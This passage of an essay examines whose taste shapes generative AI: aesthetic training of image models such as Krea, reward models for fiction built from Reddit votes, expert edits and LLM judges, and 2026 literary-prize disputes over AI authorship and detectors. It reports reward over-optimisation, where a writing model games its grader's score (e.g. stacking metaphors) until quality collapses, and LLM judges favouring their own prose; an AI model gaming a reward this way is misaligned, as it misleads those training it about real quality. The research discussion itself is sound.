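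Krea's model followed requests for ugliness better than the other versions of Flux that Guo and colleagues tested, even though it was trained towards one team's taste. They think this is probably because Krea started from a version without earlier aesthetic training and didn't train it heavily, or because training towards one team's taste instead of a general standard preserved some flexibility. If the second explanation is right, it helped that Krea had its own taste, but neither explanation depends on Krea having admitted this.

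Openness does give users a choice. Someone who knows a model has a particular look can pick it for that reason, as she might subscribe to a magazine because she likes its editor. She can also complain about the look or use another model. Few users of early versions of Stable Diffusion could have known that a photography contest had influenced their pictures.

LAION did publish the predictor's code and data, and Schuhmann recorded a video about his choices. Taylor and colleagues still had trouble finding one of the datasets, and they found the video, which search engines don't list, only by searching LAION's old chat messages. Publishing information about a partiality doesn't make it open if the people affected are unlikely to find that information.

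A label can also reveal little. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and explains that it offers users "pleasant surprises in the form of diverse, visually interesting images". Almost any company could describe its model that way. Users can learn from the label that the model has a taste, but not whose it is or which pictures it disfavors.

By May 2026, when it announced its next model, Krea 2, Krea wanted AI to be a medium that feels "unopinionated" (Krea, 2026). Lee, Millon and colleagues describe real steps in that direction in *Krea 2 Technical Report*. They used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor images, because scoring programs may score deliberate blur as a defect. They also trained a separate program to expand users' short prompts into detailed ones, and had to keep rewarding variety throughout its training because it tended to settle into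 one safe, high-scoring style. Users can steer the style with their own pictures, and Krea offers to turn a user's collection of images into a personal "taste profile".

The company's own taste still matters. Lee and colleagues selected a small set of "highly aesthetic" images by hand for one stage of training. For a later stage, they collected all the human preference judgments in house, from people who knew the model well, and also used that data to train the reward model that scores pictures for beauty. A small group of insiders therefore influences the results for everyone who types a prompt without adding a picture. These insiders may have excellent taste, but users learn less about their role from the word "unopinionated" than they did from the old label. Krea has since withdrawn FLUX.1 Krea, the model that came with the old label, from its service, so customers there can no longer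 choose it.

Building a particular taste into a model is more legitimate when the company declares it than when the company hides it, if users can act on the declaration. To do so, they need to know enough about the taste to decide whether they share it, and to have other models to choose from. A company might disclose that most of its raters are photographers who prefer film grain to gloss. That disclosure still wouldn't entitle the company to ignore a user who asks for gloss. Taylor and colleagues want developers to describe their models' tastes in roughly this way, but doubt that companies have much reason to. A company that admits its model suits only some tastes can no longer easily claim that the model is the best.

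## What does a writing model learn from each kind of judge?

Companies that train writing models can choose from the same kinds of judges as companies that train image models, and researchers have published enough detail to compare several of the options. What a model learns depends partly on who gives the feedback and partly on the form the feedback takes. A vote shows only which of two stories the voter liked more, while an edit shows which words the editor would change, and a written critique can explain what went wrong.

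### Votes from a story forum

Fein and colleagues took their Reddit votes from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post stories in reply to short prompts and others vote on them. A story's votes depend on more than how much people like it. One posted in the first hour has more time to collect votes than one posted the next day, so the researchers paired two stories only if the one with more votes had also appeared later. The more popular story was also the longer one in about 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until the longer story was the more popular one only half the time.

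These precautions mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no correction for length, reached 70%. However, it usually scored the longer story higher, so a writing model trained on its scores would probably have learned to ramble.

With both precautions, 43,827 training pairs were enough for the best reward model to reach 78% accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate of the general-purpose language models given the same test without special training, reached 73%. The votes were free, and all the computing, including failed runs, took about 500 hours on one common graphics processor.

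Stories that won the vote more often contained a character's inner thoughts, witty or darkly funny dialogue, or warm family relationships, while losing stories more often explained an invented world at length. Many winners had a twist. In one, which was limited to 50 words, a woman sings to thunderous applause, then pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. The joke works for someone scrolling through a dozen replies, but a model trained on such votes might also end stories with a twist when it doesn't suit them, such as a story about a dead child.

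An earlier version of the paper by Fein and colleagues cites reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged. These users voted for their own amusement and hadn't agreed to judge stories for anyone else. The researchers asked Reddit whether its terms allowed them to release the data, but had received no reply when they submitted the paper. The votes are therefore fairly good evidence of what one forum liked, but they give its members no particular right to decide what a chatbot's users read.

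### What an editor changes

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used professional writers' edits instead. Language models drafted 1,282 paragraphs, and the writers revised them, making about eight edits to each. The researchers treated every revised paragraph as better than its draft, and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. They trained the Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 of these pairs, less than a fortieth of the number Fein and colleagues used.

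An edited pair is a well-controlled comparison because both versions have nearly the same content, so they differ mostly in wording. An editor working on the widower's story would probably cut the last paragraph, about cities making strangers of us all, but she wouldn't replace the widower with a mother practising chest compressions. A reward model trained on edits can therefore learn to recognise polished prose, but it gets little evidence about which stories are worth telling.

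To check the reward model, Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models draft 100 short texts and produce 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Writers preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

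The writers earned $100 for every ten sets they ranked, so the 300 rankings cost about $3,000, which is cheap for expert judgment. But all nine were recruited through the mailing lists of leading MFA programmes, and MFA students had edited the training paragraphs, so we can't tell from this test whether experts with a different education would agree.

For a later version of the reward model, the researchers added human writing. They gave a score of 10 to every paragraph by five award-winning authors and 7.5 to every paragraph by MFA students whose work had appeared in magazines such as *The Paris Review*. This version then gave passages by 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while language models working from short prompts got medians between 4.8 and 6.6. The ranking may well be right, but the model was trained on scores based on the verdicts of prize juries and magazine editors,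 so its ranking isn't independent evidence that those gatekeepers chose well.

### Two reward models on the same pairs

The Writing Quality Reward Model's 74% accuracy is an average over five sets of comparisons. Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on the same five sets, so we can compare a model trained on crowd votes with one trained on expert edits. The table shows how often each model, and GPT-4o as an LLM judge, agreed with the recorded verdict.

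| Texts compared | Trained on Reddit votes | Trained on expert edits | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human text and an AI text | 50.2% | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Long stories, some human and some AI | 47.2% | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 47.8% | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Two human texts | 66.8% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| Two chatbot answers, judged by Arena visitors | 53.8% | 51.0% | 55.4% |

The expert-trained model's high score in the first row is weak evidence that it can judge writing. Pangram, the program that detects AI writing, scored 100% on the same pairs, so the human text must have been the recorded winner every time, and a model can get a perfect score there just by marking down machine prose. The expert-trained model had learned to do roughly that from the edits, since every training pair contained a machine's paragraph and a repaired version of it. The other model had learned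 from stories that people posted on Reddit, nearly all of them before chatbots were common, so its training had not taught it to mark down chatbot prose. Without the first row, the expert-trained model's average falls from 74% to 68%.

The two reward models did equally well when people wrote both texts in a pair. Much of the gap between the models therefore seems to come from the kinds of text they were trained on, and less from any difference in taste between Reddit's voters and professional writers. But that comparison had only about 300 pairs, so it could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

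The last row is a reason not to treat crowds as interchangeable. Reddit's votes barely helped predict those of Arena's visitors, and none of the systems that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested scored above 60% on these pairs. Arena's visitors may have voted carelessly, or for something other than good writing, such as a useful answer.

### Pairs without easy clues

Plain mistakes, like machine prose, can make a reward model look like a better judge of writing than it is. *Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, the set of 1,800 pairs without grammatical or factual errors on which standard reward models averaged 52.7%. In a typical English pair, the annotators had given one text a 3, for original work fit to publish, and the other a 2, for competent but predictable work. A reward model that had mainly learned to spot defects would have little basis for choosing between them.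 Collecting such verdicts is slow, since the 11 annotators needed a combined 88 hours of training before they started.

The 52.7% average may be slightly off. Two of the four standard reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which suggests somebody copied a row by mistake. Leaving one out raises the average only to 53.5%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

It is harder to say what would work better. *Beyond Correctness* credits written reasoning, because the reward model that reached 81.8% on the English pairs explained its reasons before choosing. But another reward model of the same size also reasoned first and reached only 56.8%, so reasoning can't explain the 25-point gap between them. Among general-purpose LLM judges, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't, scored 68.7%.

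Fein and colleagues found that training a reward model to write out reasons before its verdict made it less accurate (72%) than the version that only named the winner. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons used in training, and their quality may explain the lower accuracy. People can also like a story for qualities they find hard to describe, and a model that must give reasons may put too much weight on qualities that are easy to name.

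The results by genre are less informative than they look. One reward model agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of the Chinese poetry pairs and another on only 18.2%, which *Beyond Correctness* takes as a sign of serious instability. But nearly all the figures for Chinese poetry are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that there were 11 pairs. If so, the first model agreed with the annotators on nine pairs and the second on two.

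### From principles to a reward

An LLM judge can replace human raters altogether once somebody has told it what to look for. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for Chinese greetings, such as Spring Festival messages, in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*. One language model wrote bad greetings meant to pass as good, and a second, the judge, labelled greetings good or bad. When the judge made a mistake, a third model analysed the error and suggested a change to the judge's instructions. The researchers repeated this until the instructions worked well.

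The researchers then trained a small model to write greetings, using the LLM judge's answer, 1 for good or 0 for bad, as the reward. Trained human evaluators approved 95.0% of the model's greetings for popular occasions, up from 57.6% before training. A version trained with an ordinary reward model got 94.6%, so the LLM judge's main advantage was that it took fewer steps to set up.

Wei and colleagues also found that an LLM judge's verdict can depend heavily on the framing of the question. To choose training pairs for the rival version, they had one model argue for a greeting and another argue against it before a third decided. Without the model arguing in favour, the system accepted only 7.4% of the greetings labelled good. Without the one arguing against, it accepted all the good greetings and almost all the bad ones.

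The labels "good" and "bad" came from users' behaviour. Good greetings were those that people had often clicked on and copied, so the judge's written principles partly describe what was popular. This makes sense for New Year messages, since a greeting that thousands of people copy must suit many senders. A judge that favours sentences anyone could have sent would be less useful to a novelist.

### A metaphor in every sentence

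Any of these rewards can fail through over-optimisation, which means pushing a score so hard that it stops tracking the quality it stood for. Suppose raters of the neighbour story prefer drafts with vivid imagery, and no draft they see has more than four metaphors. The reward model learns to add one point per metaphor. Suppose also that readers' actual enjoyment, for m metaphors, is:

enjoyment = m − m²/8

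Enjoyment rises from 0 to 2 as the number of metaphors goes from zero to four, so the score and readers' enjoyment rise together across all the drafts the raters saw. But training keeps adding metaphors because they raise the score. At eight metaphors, enjoyment is back to 0, and at twelve it is −6, although the reward model gives that draft its highest score yet. An early draft might say that the noise came through the ceiling like a slow pulse. By the end of training, the stairs are a throat, the door is a held breath, the neighbour's kettle is a small grey storm, and readers can't tell what happened upstairs. The raters reasonably liked imagery, but they never saw a draft with too much of it, so the reward model couldn't learn at what point more imagery makes a draft worse.

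In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories, using a copy of the same model to grade them. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic, stood in for a human expert. Opus's scores for the stories rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while the small grader's scores kept rising. At its best, this training produced only 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on Opus's scores.

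To fix this, the researchers had the expert, Opus, critique the latest stories every few hundred steps, and trained the grader to reproduce those critiques before continuing. This achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with as little as a twentieth of the expert's labour, and all of it with about a third of the labour. When the grader learned only from Opus's numerical scores, the writing model over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update, even when Opus graded as many stories as in the most thorough version.

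This is good evidence that the form of feedback matters, because the expert was the same in both cases. A critique can show whether the metaphors or the ending caused the trouble, which a mark of 40 out of 100 can't. Critiques worked as well without marks as with them, so a human expert who dislikes giving marks could leave them out.

Even the lightest version needed 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. The nine writers in the editing study earned about $10 for ranking three short passages. At $10 each, the first 3,000 critiques would cost $30,000. Training directly on an expert's verdicts took up to about 100,000 verdicts, which would cost up to roughly $1 million at the same rate. A critique would probably cost more than $10, because the expert has to read a whole story and explain its faults.

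Direct training raised the small model's score by 39 points out of 100, but Opus awarded the points, so this shows only that the model learned to write stories Opus scores highly. Further training on Opus's scores eventually made the stories too much alike, though later than training with a worse judge had, and Ye and Benton had to decide by hand when to stop.

### Whose taste does an LLM judge have?

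Some of Opus's taste in that experiment came from the two researchers. In their prompt, they told Opus that it generally disliked clichés, "explicit philosophical musings" and overwrought writing, and that it had no preference about themes. The widower's story would lose marks for its closing remark about cities because of a sentence in that prompt. The rest of Opus's taste came from its training, including texts and human judgments that outsiders can't inspect. A company that replaces its raters with an LLM judge therefore still depends on people's taste, but another company chose those people, probably for other purposes.

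An LLM judge may also favour its own writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed a language model a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model's own version of the scene. Ernaux describes the food and her family's resentment at how the staff treated them. The narrator in the model's version announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred its own version and praised its emotional depth. It seems to have favoured its version because the narrator explains the point, as the widower's story does in its last paragraph.

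The researchers picked this example, but GPT-4o's result in the first row of the table is more systematic. It agreed with the recorded verdict 7.5% of the time, so it chose the AI text over the human one in more than nine pairs out of ten. The bias varies with the prompt and the model. GPT-4o's score rose to 39.5% when its prompt included five examples of good judgments, and the later model o3 reached 67.7% without any. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not describe current judges.

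An AI judge might favour its own output because it detects its own style, or because it gives higher scores to features that most AI writing shares. In the first case, a company could avoid the bias by training its model with a judge from another company. In the second, that judge would have much the same bias. Researchers could distinguish the two by having each of several models judge its own stories, the other models' stories and stories by people.

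### Time is a river

Models from different companies sometimes write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* asked 25 language models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. It reports that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, and warns that this sameness threatens human creativity in the long run.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. They also obtained answers from 43 models in the original project, of which 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. They therefore reject the description of two clusters, but such heavy use of one metaphor doesn't show that the models are original.

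Their other criticisms are more damaging. Time turned out to be one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. *Artificial Hivemind* also used a program to score how similar pairs of answers were, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because answers to the same request share a subject and a format. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the sameness. But neither team collected answers from people. If most people would also compare time to a river, the models may have learned a common human metaphor.

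So many companies' models share this habit that no single company's raters can be responsible for it. The models learned from much the same web text, and many also learned from people who may favor familiar wording, as the study of typical text suggests. Some may have learned from each other's output. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by changing the prompt, so the models can produce other metaphors, but their measure of variety doesn't show whether those metaphors were good.

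### The judge or the method?

Some of the differences between these writing judges clearly come from the method, because results changed even when the judge stayed the same. Reddit votes produced a much better reward model once the researchers corrected for timing and length, and Opus's marks were far more useful for training when it explained them.

The effect of the judge is harder to isolate, because most studies change the texts along with the judges. The best evidence that the judge matters is the blind test in which MFA writers and general readers judged the same excerpts and reached opposite verdicts on prompted AI prose. But that study didn't train a separate model on each group's choices.

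A company could run the missing experiment by showing the same few thousand pairs of AI stories to forum users, professional editors and an LLM judge, then training three copies of the same writing model, one on each set of verdicts. New forum users and editors would compare the results without knowing which model wrote what. If both groups preferred the model trained on editors' choices, the company could satisfy both by hiring editors. If each group preferred the model trained on its own kind of judge, better filtering and longer critiques would only make each model match one group's taste more closely.

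## Should the judge know that a machine made the work?

Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't tell their readers which excerpts a language model had written, which was sensible in an experiment on prose. Outside experiments, people usually want to know who wrote what they are reading. In 2026, several literary prizes had to decide how much it should matter to a jury who wrote a work.

### What a blind judge misses

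The case for blind judging is that knowing a work's origin can distort how a judge sees it. A juror may call the ending of the widower's story hollow if she thinks a machine wrote it, but tender if she thinks a widower did. Hume wanted critics to set aside friendship and envy for a similar reason.

Supporters of informed judging think a judge should assess how a work was made, and their usual example is forgery. A perfect copy of a Vermeer looks as good as the original, but the copyist didn't have to work out how to paint it. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred artworks labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. This shows that people care about origins, but it doesn't show that they are right to care. Danto went further, using Warhol's boxes to argue that two things can look alike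 and still differ as art.

Whether the judge should know depends on what the judge is choosing. A parent looking for a bedtime story needs only the text. A prize jury usually rewards a person for having written well, and uses the text as evidence of what that person did. Juries that read entries without names were never completely blind, because until recently they could assume that a person had written each entry.

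### One painting, two labels

Psychologists have measured the effect of knowing a work's origin by showing people the same work with different labels. Bellaiche and colleagues showed 149 people 30 paintings, all made by AI, and randomly labeled each painting as human-made or AI-made for each person. People rated each painting from 1 to 5.

The "human" paintings were rated higher on every measure, by 0.17 standard deviations for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for what the painting was worth. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen "human" rating would be higher than a randomly chosen "AI" rating about 55% of the time for liking and 67% of the time for worth.

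*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) reports six similar experiments with 2,965 people in total. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, half of them labelled as AI-made, and the overall gap in ratings was 0.51. Bellaiche and colleagues reported a much smaller figure for liking, but they calculated it differently. Their gaps would range from about 0.22 for liking to 0.82 for worth if calculated in the same way as the 0.51.

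In the second experiment, each of 415 people saw only one kind of labelling. Images labelled as AI-made still got lower ratings for skill and price than unlabelled ones, but the differences in qualities such as colour and complexity mostly disappeared. Part of the original effect therefore probably came from people seeing both labels side by side. In a later experiment, a painting labelled as human-made got higher ratings after an "AI" painting than after another "human" one. A juror reading a mixed pile of labelled entries might make the same comparison.

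Readers react to labels too. In Porter and Machery's poetry study, people gave poems lower ratings when told a machine had written them, even though they preferred the machine's poems overall.

### What readers would pay for the ending

A reader gives up nothing by rating a machine's story lower. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would also give up less to read one. They had GPT-4 write a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the American author Jason Brown. They told half of their 654 participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe Brown had.

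The story broke off in the middle. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it, up to six. A computer drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount and read the ending. Under this rule, people do best by stating what the ending is worth to them, because a higher offer may make them give up more than that, and a lower one may leave them without an ending they wanted.

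The AI label lowered people's assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But it made almost no difference to the money and time they offered. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and their reading times differed by about 2%. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same for the "AI" story.

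Abel and Johnson conclude that people's professed bias may be a poor guide to what they will pay. The result may not apply to a bookshop, though. The participants had already read half the story, and someone who wants to know what happens next may pay a few cents whether a person or a machine wrote it. They also made their offers in private, whereas people may buy a human author's novel partly to show support for authors.

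The label also changed what people expected to happen. Those who thought ChatGPT was the author were 8.5 percentage points more likely to predict that the professor would use AI for his own writing, so they interpreted the same text somewhat differently from the others.

### Prejudice or a fair interest?

People can have good reasons to rate a work lower when it is labelled as AI-made. Calling a painting skilful partly praises the painter, so a viewer may reasonably give less credit if nobody held a brush. The experiments suggest that the lower ratings reflect both prejudice and a reasonable interest in a work's origin. Labels had their largest effects on judgments of skill, price, profundity and authenticity, which can reasonably depend on how a work was made. But Abel and Johnson's participants also found the writing more predictable when they thought a machine had written it, which is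 hard to defend because a paragraph is equally predictable whoever wrote it.

Bellaiche and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people became less biased against computer-made art after watching robots physically produce it. If people had objected only to the lack of human experience behind the art, watching a robot make it shouldn't have reduced their bias. Some may want to see signs of effort.

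Researchers could separate prejudice from a reasonable interest by giving readers different accounts of how the same story was made. They could tell some readers that a writer who had lost a son spent a year on the story about the training dummy. They could tell others that a professional with no such experience wrote it in an afternoon for a fee, and a third group that a chatbot produced it from a single prompt. If readers care about experience and effort, the hurried professional should lose nearly as many marks as the chatbot. If only the chatbot loses marks, readers are reacting to the fact that it is a machine.

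A reader might reply that she wants to hear from a person, even a lazy one. That is a good reason to choose one book over another, but not to judge a book's sentences clumsy. To distinguish a reasonable interest in the author from a general dislike of machines, the experiment could include a memoir of grief and a limerick. Interest in the author should matter much more for the memoir, while dislike of machines would lower both ratings by about the same amount.

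When people compare human and AI drafts for preference learning, there is a practical argument for hiding who wrote each one. A reward model is given only the text. If raters marked down drafts because they knew a machine had written them, the reward model would learn to penalise whatever wording those drafts had in common, and would then penalise people who write that way.

### Entries with a guardian

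Japan's Hoshi award, for fiction based on scientific ideas, has rules covering the use of AI. According to Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026), the award's 13th edition received 2,107 entries, and the organisers counted 491 of them as partly AI-made. A year earlier, the figure was 93 out of 1,657. Entries without AI barely increased, from 1,564 to 1,616. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the grand prize winner, had used AI at some stage.

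The rules published by Nikkei accept entries from non-humans if they have a guardian or agent the organisers can contact. The judges receive no personal information about entrants. AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* reported that earlier rules also banned using AI text word for word and required entrants to keep records of their process.

The three winners used AI in very different ways, so their prizes should not all be counted as wins for machine writing. In *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a catalogue of such cases, Yu reports that the grand prize winner apparently used AI only to invent the name of a fictional disease. Another winner described the work as closer to choosing than to writing, and a third heavily rewrote material from ChatGPT. Four winners are too few to show whether AI improved anyone's chances, and the organisers may have questioned winners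 more closely than other entrants.

Other prizes have looked at how AI was used and decided it didn't matter. Rie Kudan's novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's best known, in 2024. Kudan later estimated that ChatGPT was involved in about one page out of 143, in replies given by an AI in the story. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Author Who Won Award Using 2% ChatGPT* reports that the jury said AI use had not been an issue. Knowing about it may even improve the novel, since the fictional AI's lines come from a real one.

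### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had much more trouble, because its entrants had promised their work was their own. In May 2026 it named the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir Caribbean regional winner for "The Serpent in the Grove". The magazine Granta, which had no part in the judging, published the story on its website. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) recounts that on 18 May Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who had compared crowds with theatre experts, posted that a fully AI-generated story seemed to have won. Pangram, the detection program, had rated the story as 100% AI-generated. Two other regional winners soon faced similar accusations.

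Nazir denied using AI to write the story and told the Observer that he dictates his writing because of chronic health conditions. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, replied that all the shortlisted writers had said they used no AI. Its director-general, Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the foundation didn't run unpublished stories through detectors because of concerns about consent and ownership, and had to work on "the principle of trust".

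Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), reported that the magazine had asked Claude about the story. Claude found it "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though it also pointed to passages that didn't fit the pattern. A chatbot's opinion is weaker evidence than a detector's score, since nobody had measured how often Claude gets such questions wrong. Rausing herself cautioned that the truth might never be known, and that AI-generated criticism of these writers might itself be biased.

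The foundation then spent a month reviewing the winning stories without using AI tools. It interviewed all the regional winners about their creative process and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". On 30 June, the foundation named Nazir the overall winner (Scroll, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

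Granta ended its partnership with the prize anyway. Dancey-Downs writes in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that the magazine will no longer enter publishing partnerships that it has no editorial control over. The foundation stood by its decision but postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to review its rules, according to *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* in The Guardian (Nigeria).

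### Twenty-seven hours of drafts

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", about a father who spends his family's money on exotic fish. Within days, *The Atlantic* published an article by Vauhini Vara suggesting that the story was AI-generated. ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026) reports that the AI detector Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life.

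The prize opened a review on 11 October. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. They found four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the trustees confirmed the award on 11 November. From 2027, the prize will require AI declarations and give judges guidance on raising concerns.

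NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that *The Atlantic* defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human. That is some evidence that the detector rarely raises false alarms, but the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flagged one human story in nine would still pass 25 in a row about 5% of the time. The journalist Ian Leslie says Pangram also passed the Commonwealth winners from 2012 to 2024, which suggests an error rate much lower than one in nine.

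But results for old stories may not carry over to new ones. Writers now read chatbot prose every day, and it may influence how they write. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) cites research that found "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT had become more common in both speech and published papers.

Even an accurate detector can't settle a case by itself, because the chance that a flagged story is AI-generated depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a detector catches 97% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 prizewinning stories are AI-generated, it will correctly flag 97 of them and wrongly flag 9 others, so about 92% of the flagged stories are AI-generated. If only 10 of the 1,000 are, it will flag about 10 correctly and 10 wrongly, so only about half of the flagged stories are AI-generated. Nobody knows which rate of AI use is closer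 to the truth for literary prizes.

A low score doesn't prove that a person wrote the work either. Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts by Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models, so a cheat with some technical skill could probably avoid detection.

Drafts are better evidence because they concern the particular story. They aren't proof, since someone could slowly retype a chatbot's text, but months of documents and correspondence would take some effort to fake. Documents can also count against a writer. The Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien won France's Prix du Roman Fnac, then lost his place on the Goncourt longlist after similar allegations, which he denied. In October his Canadian publisher dropped him, saying it had confirmed that he used AI in the writing process. Yu reports that an outside review had found signs of AI in the metadata of his files, and that the publisher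 still didn't know how much AI he had used.

### Who comes under suspicion

Many of the writers accused in 2026 are Black, and several are from countries far from the main centres of English and French publishing. The Radical Books Collective, which organises book clubs and literary events, called the accusations "digital lynchings". Ellah Wakatama, the chair of the Caine Prize, told NPR that the problem was racism.

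The evidence about detection software is mixed. A Stanford study in 2023 found that many detectors wrongly flagged English written by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but it predates Pangram. NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. Those studies concern non-native English, however, and their results may not apply to literary prose by Caribbean or Zimbabwean writers.

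The choice of whom to check can be unfair even if the detector is not. People ran Pangram on every Commonwealth winner since 2012 and every Caine winner. To find out whether suspicion falls unevenly, someone would have to run it on the 2026 winners of comparable prizes in London, Paris and New York, and publish all the results. New writers are also easier to suspect. The Commonwealth prize is free to enter, and many of its finalists are early in their careers. They may not have anyone who can vouch for their earlier drafts, as a novelist with a London editor does.

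Readers' judgment can be biased in the same way. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn’t Actually the AI* complains that critics of Nazir's story lumped real signs of AI writing together with phrases that were merely unfamiliar to them. The literary scholar O'Sullivan, in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, found that the story had several features typical of language models, but accepted that Nazir may have written it himself.

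Suspicion can also damage writing directly. Global Voices describes a student in Trinidad whose school runs assignments through an AI checker. Because the school treats a perfect paper as AI-written, she deliberately adds errors and loses marks for them.

### Bad taste or bad rules?

The New Statesman argues that it hardly matters who wrote "The Serpent in the Grove". It complains that the story reads like AI, full of humming, hush and odd similes, yet the jury praised its "restraint and quiet authority". The Booker Prize winner Marlon James also asked people to forget about AI and consider the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". On this view, the jury showed poor taste even if Nazir wrote every word.

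Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, blames literary institutions for the failure. She thinks their formulas for "authentic" postcolonial writing are so settled that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. The writer Kejera (2026), who was shortlisted for the prize in 2020, tested that charge in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* by rereading every winner since 2012. Kejera found shared habits, such as reflective characters and openings that quickly reveal what a story is about, but no formula. The quick openings may come from the judging, because first readers have to get through hundreds of stories in a short time.

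The critics' verdict on Nazir's story is weaker evidence of the jury's bad taste than it seems. The judges read the story without a name and presumably assumed that a person had written it. Many who mocked it online had already heard that a machine wrote it. They were in much the same position as Abel and Johnson's participants, who rated a story's literary merit lower because of the AI label alone. A fairer test would give the story, some earlier winners and some rejected entries to experienced readers who had never heard of the case. If they also ranked Nazir's story near the bottom, the complaint about the jury's taste would be much stronger.

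The contest rules were at fault in the case of a Japanese web novel whose title begins *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* In 2025 it won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award in a fantasy contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. Its author said that AI had generated most of it. Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports that AlphaPolis then changed its guidelines to ban AI-generated work and cancelled the planned book and manga. According to Yu, there are no reports that it formally revoked the awards. Learning how the novel was made didn't show that the jury and the readers had misjudged the text. AlphaPolis hadn't decided beforehand whether it wanted to reward a book written mostly by AI.

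A jury that can't tell who wrote an entry can still choose the story it prefers, but it can no longer be sure that its prize money and publicity are helping someone who can write another good one. Rausing describes the purpose of the Commonwealth prize as finding writers and bringing them to global attention, and a jury can't do that reliably from the text alone.

It also loses time. The Hayakawa SF Contest in Japan received 1,012 entries in 2026, compared with about 400 in earlier years, according to Asia Business Daily. An official at the publisher guessed that at least two or three in ten may have involved AI. Even 300 such entries would explain only about half the increase, but somebody had to read them all. Ran Satomi (2025) admits in *小説部門：講評*, a commentary on the entries to a Japanese prize for young writers, that judges can't catch every cheat, and chooses to trust the entrants anyway.

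Juries can keep most of the benefits of blind reading by choosing the winner first and then checking the writer's drafts before announcing the result. The check comes too late to influence their opinion of the prose, and a writer who passes it can cite it if somebody later posts a detector score.

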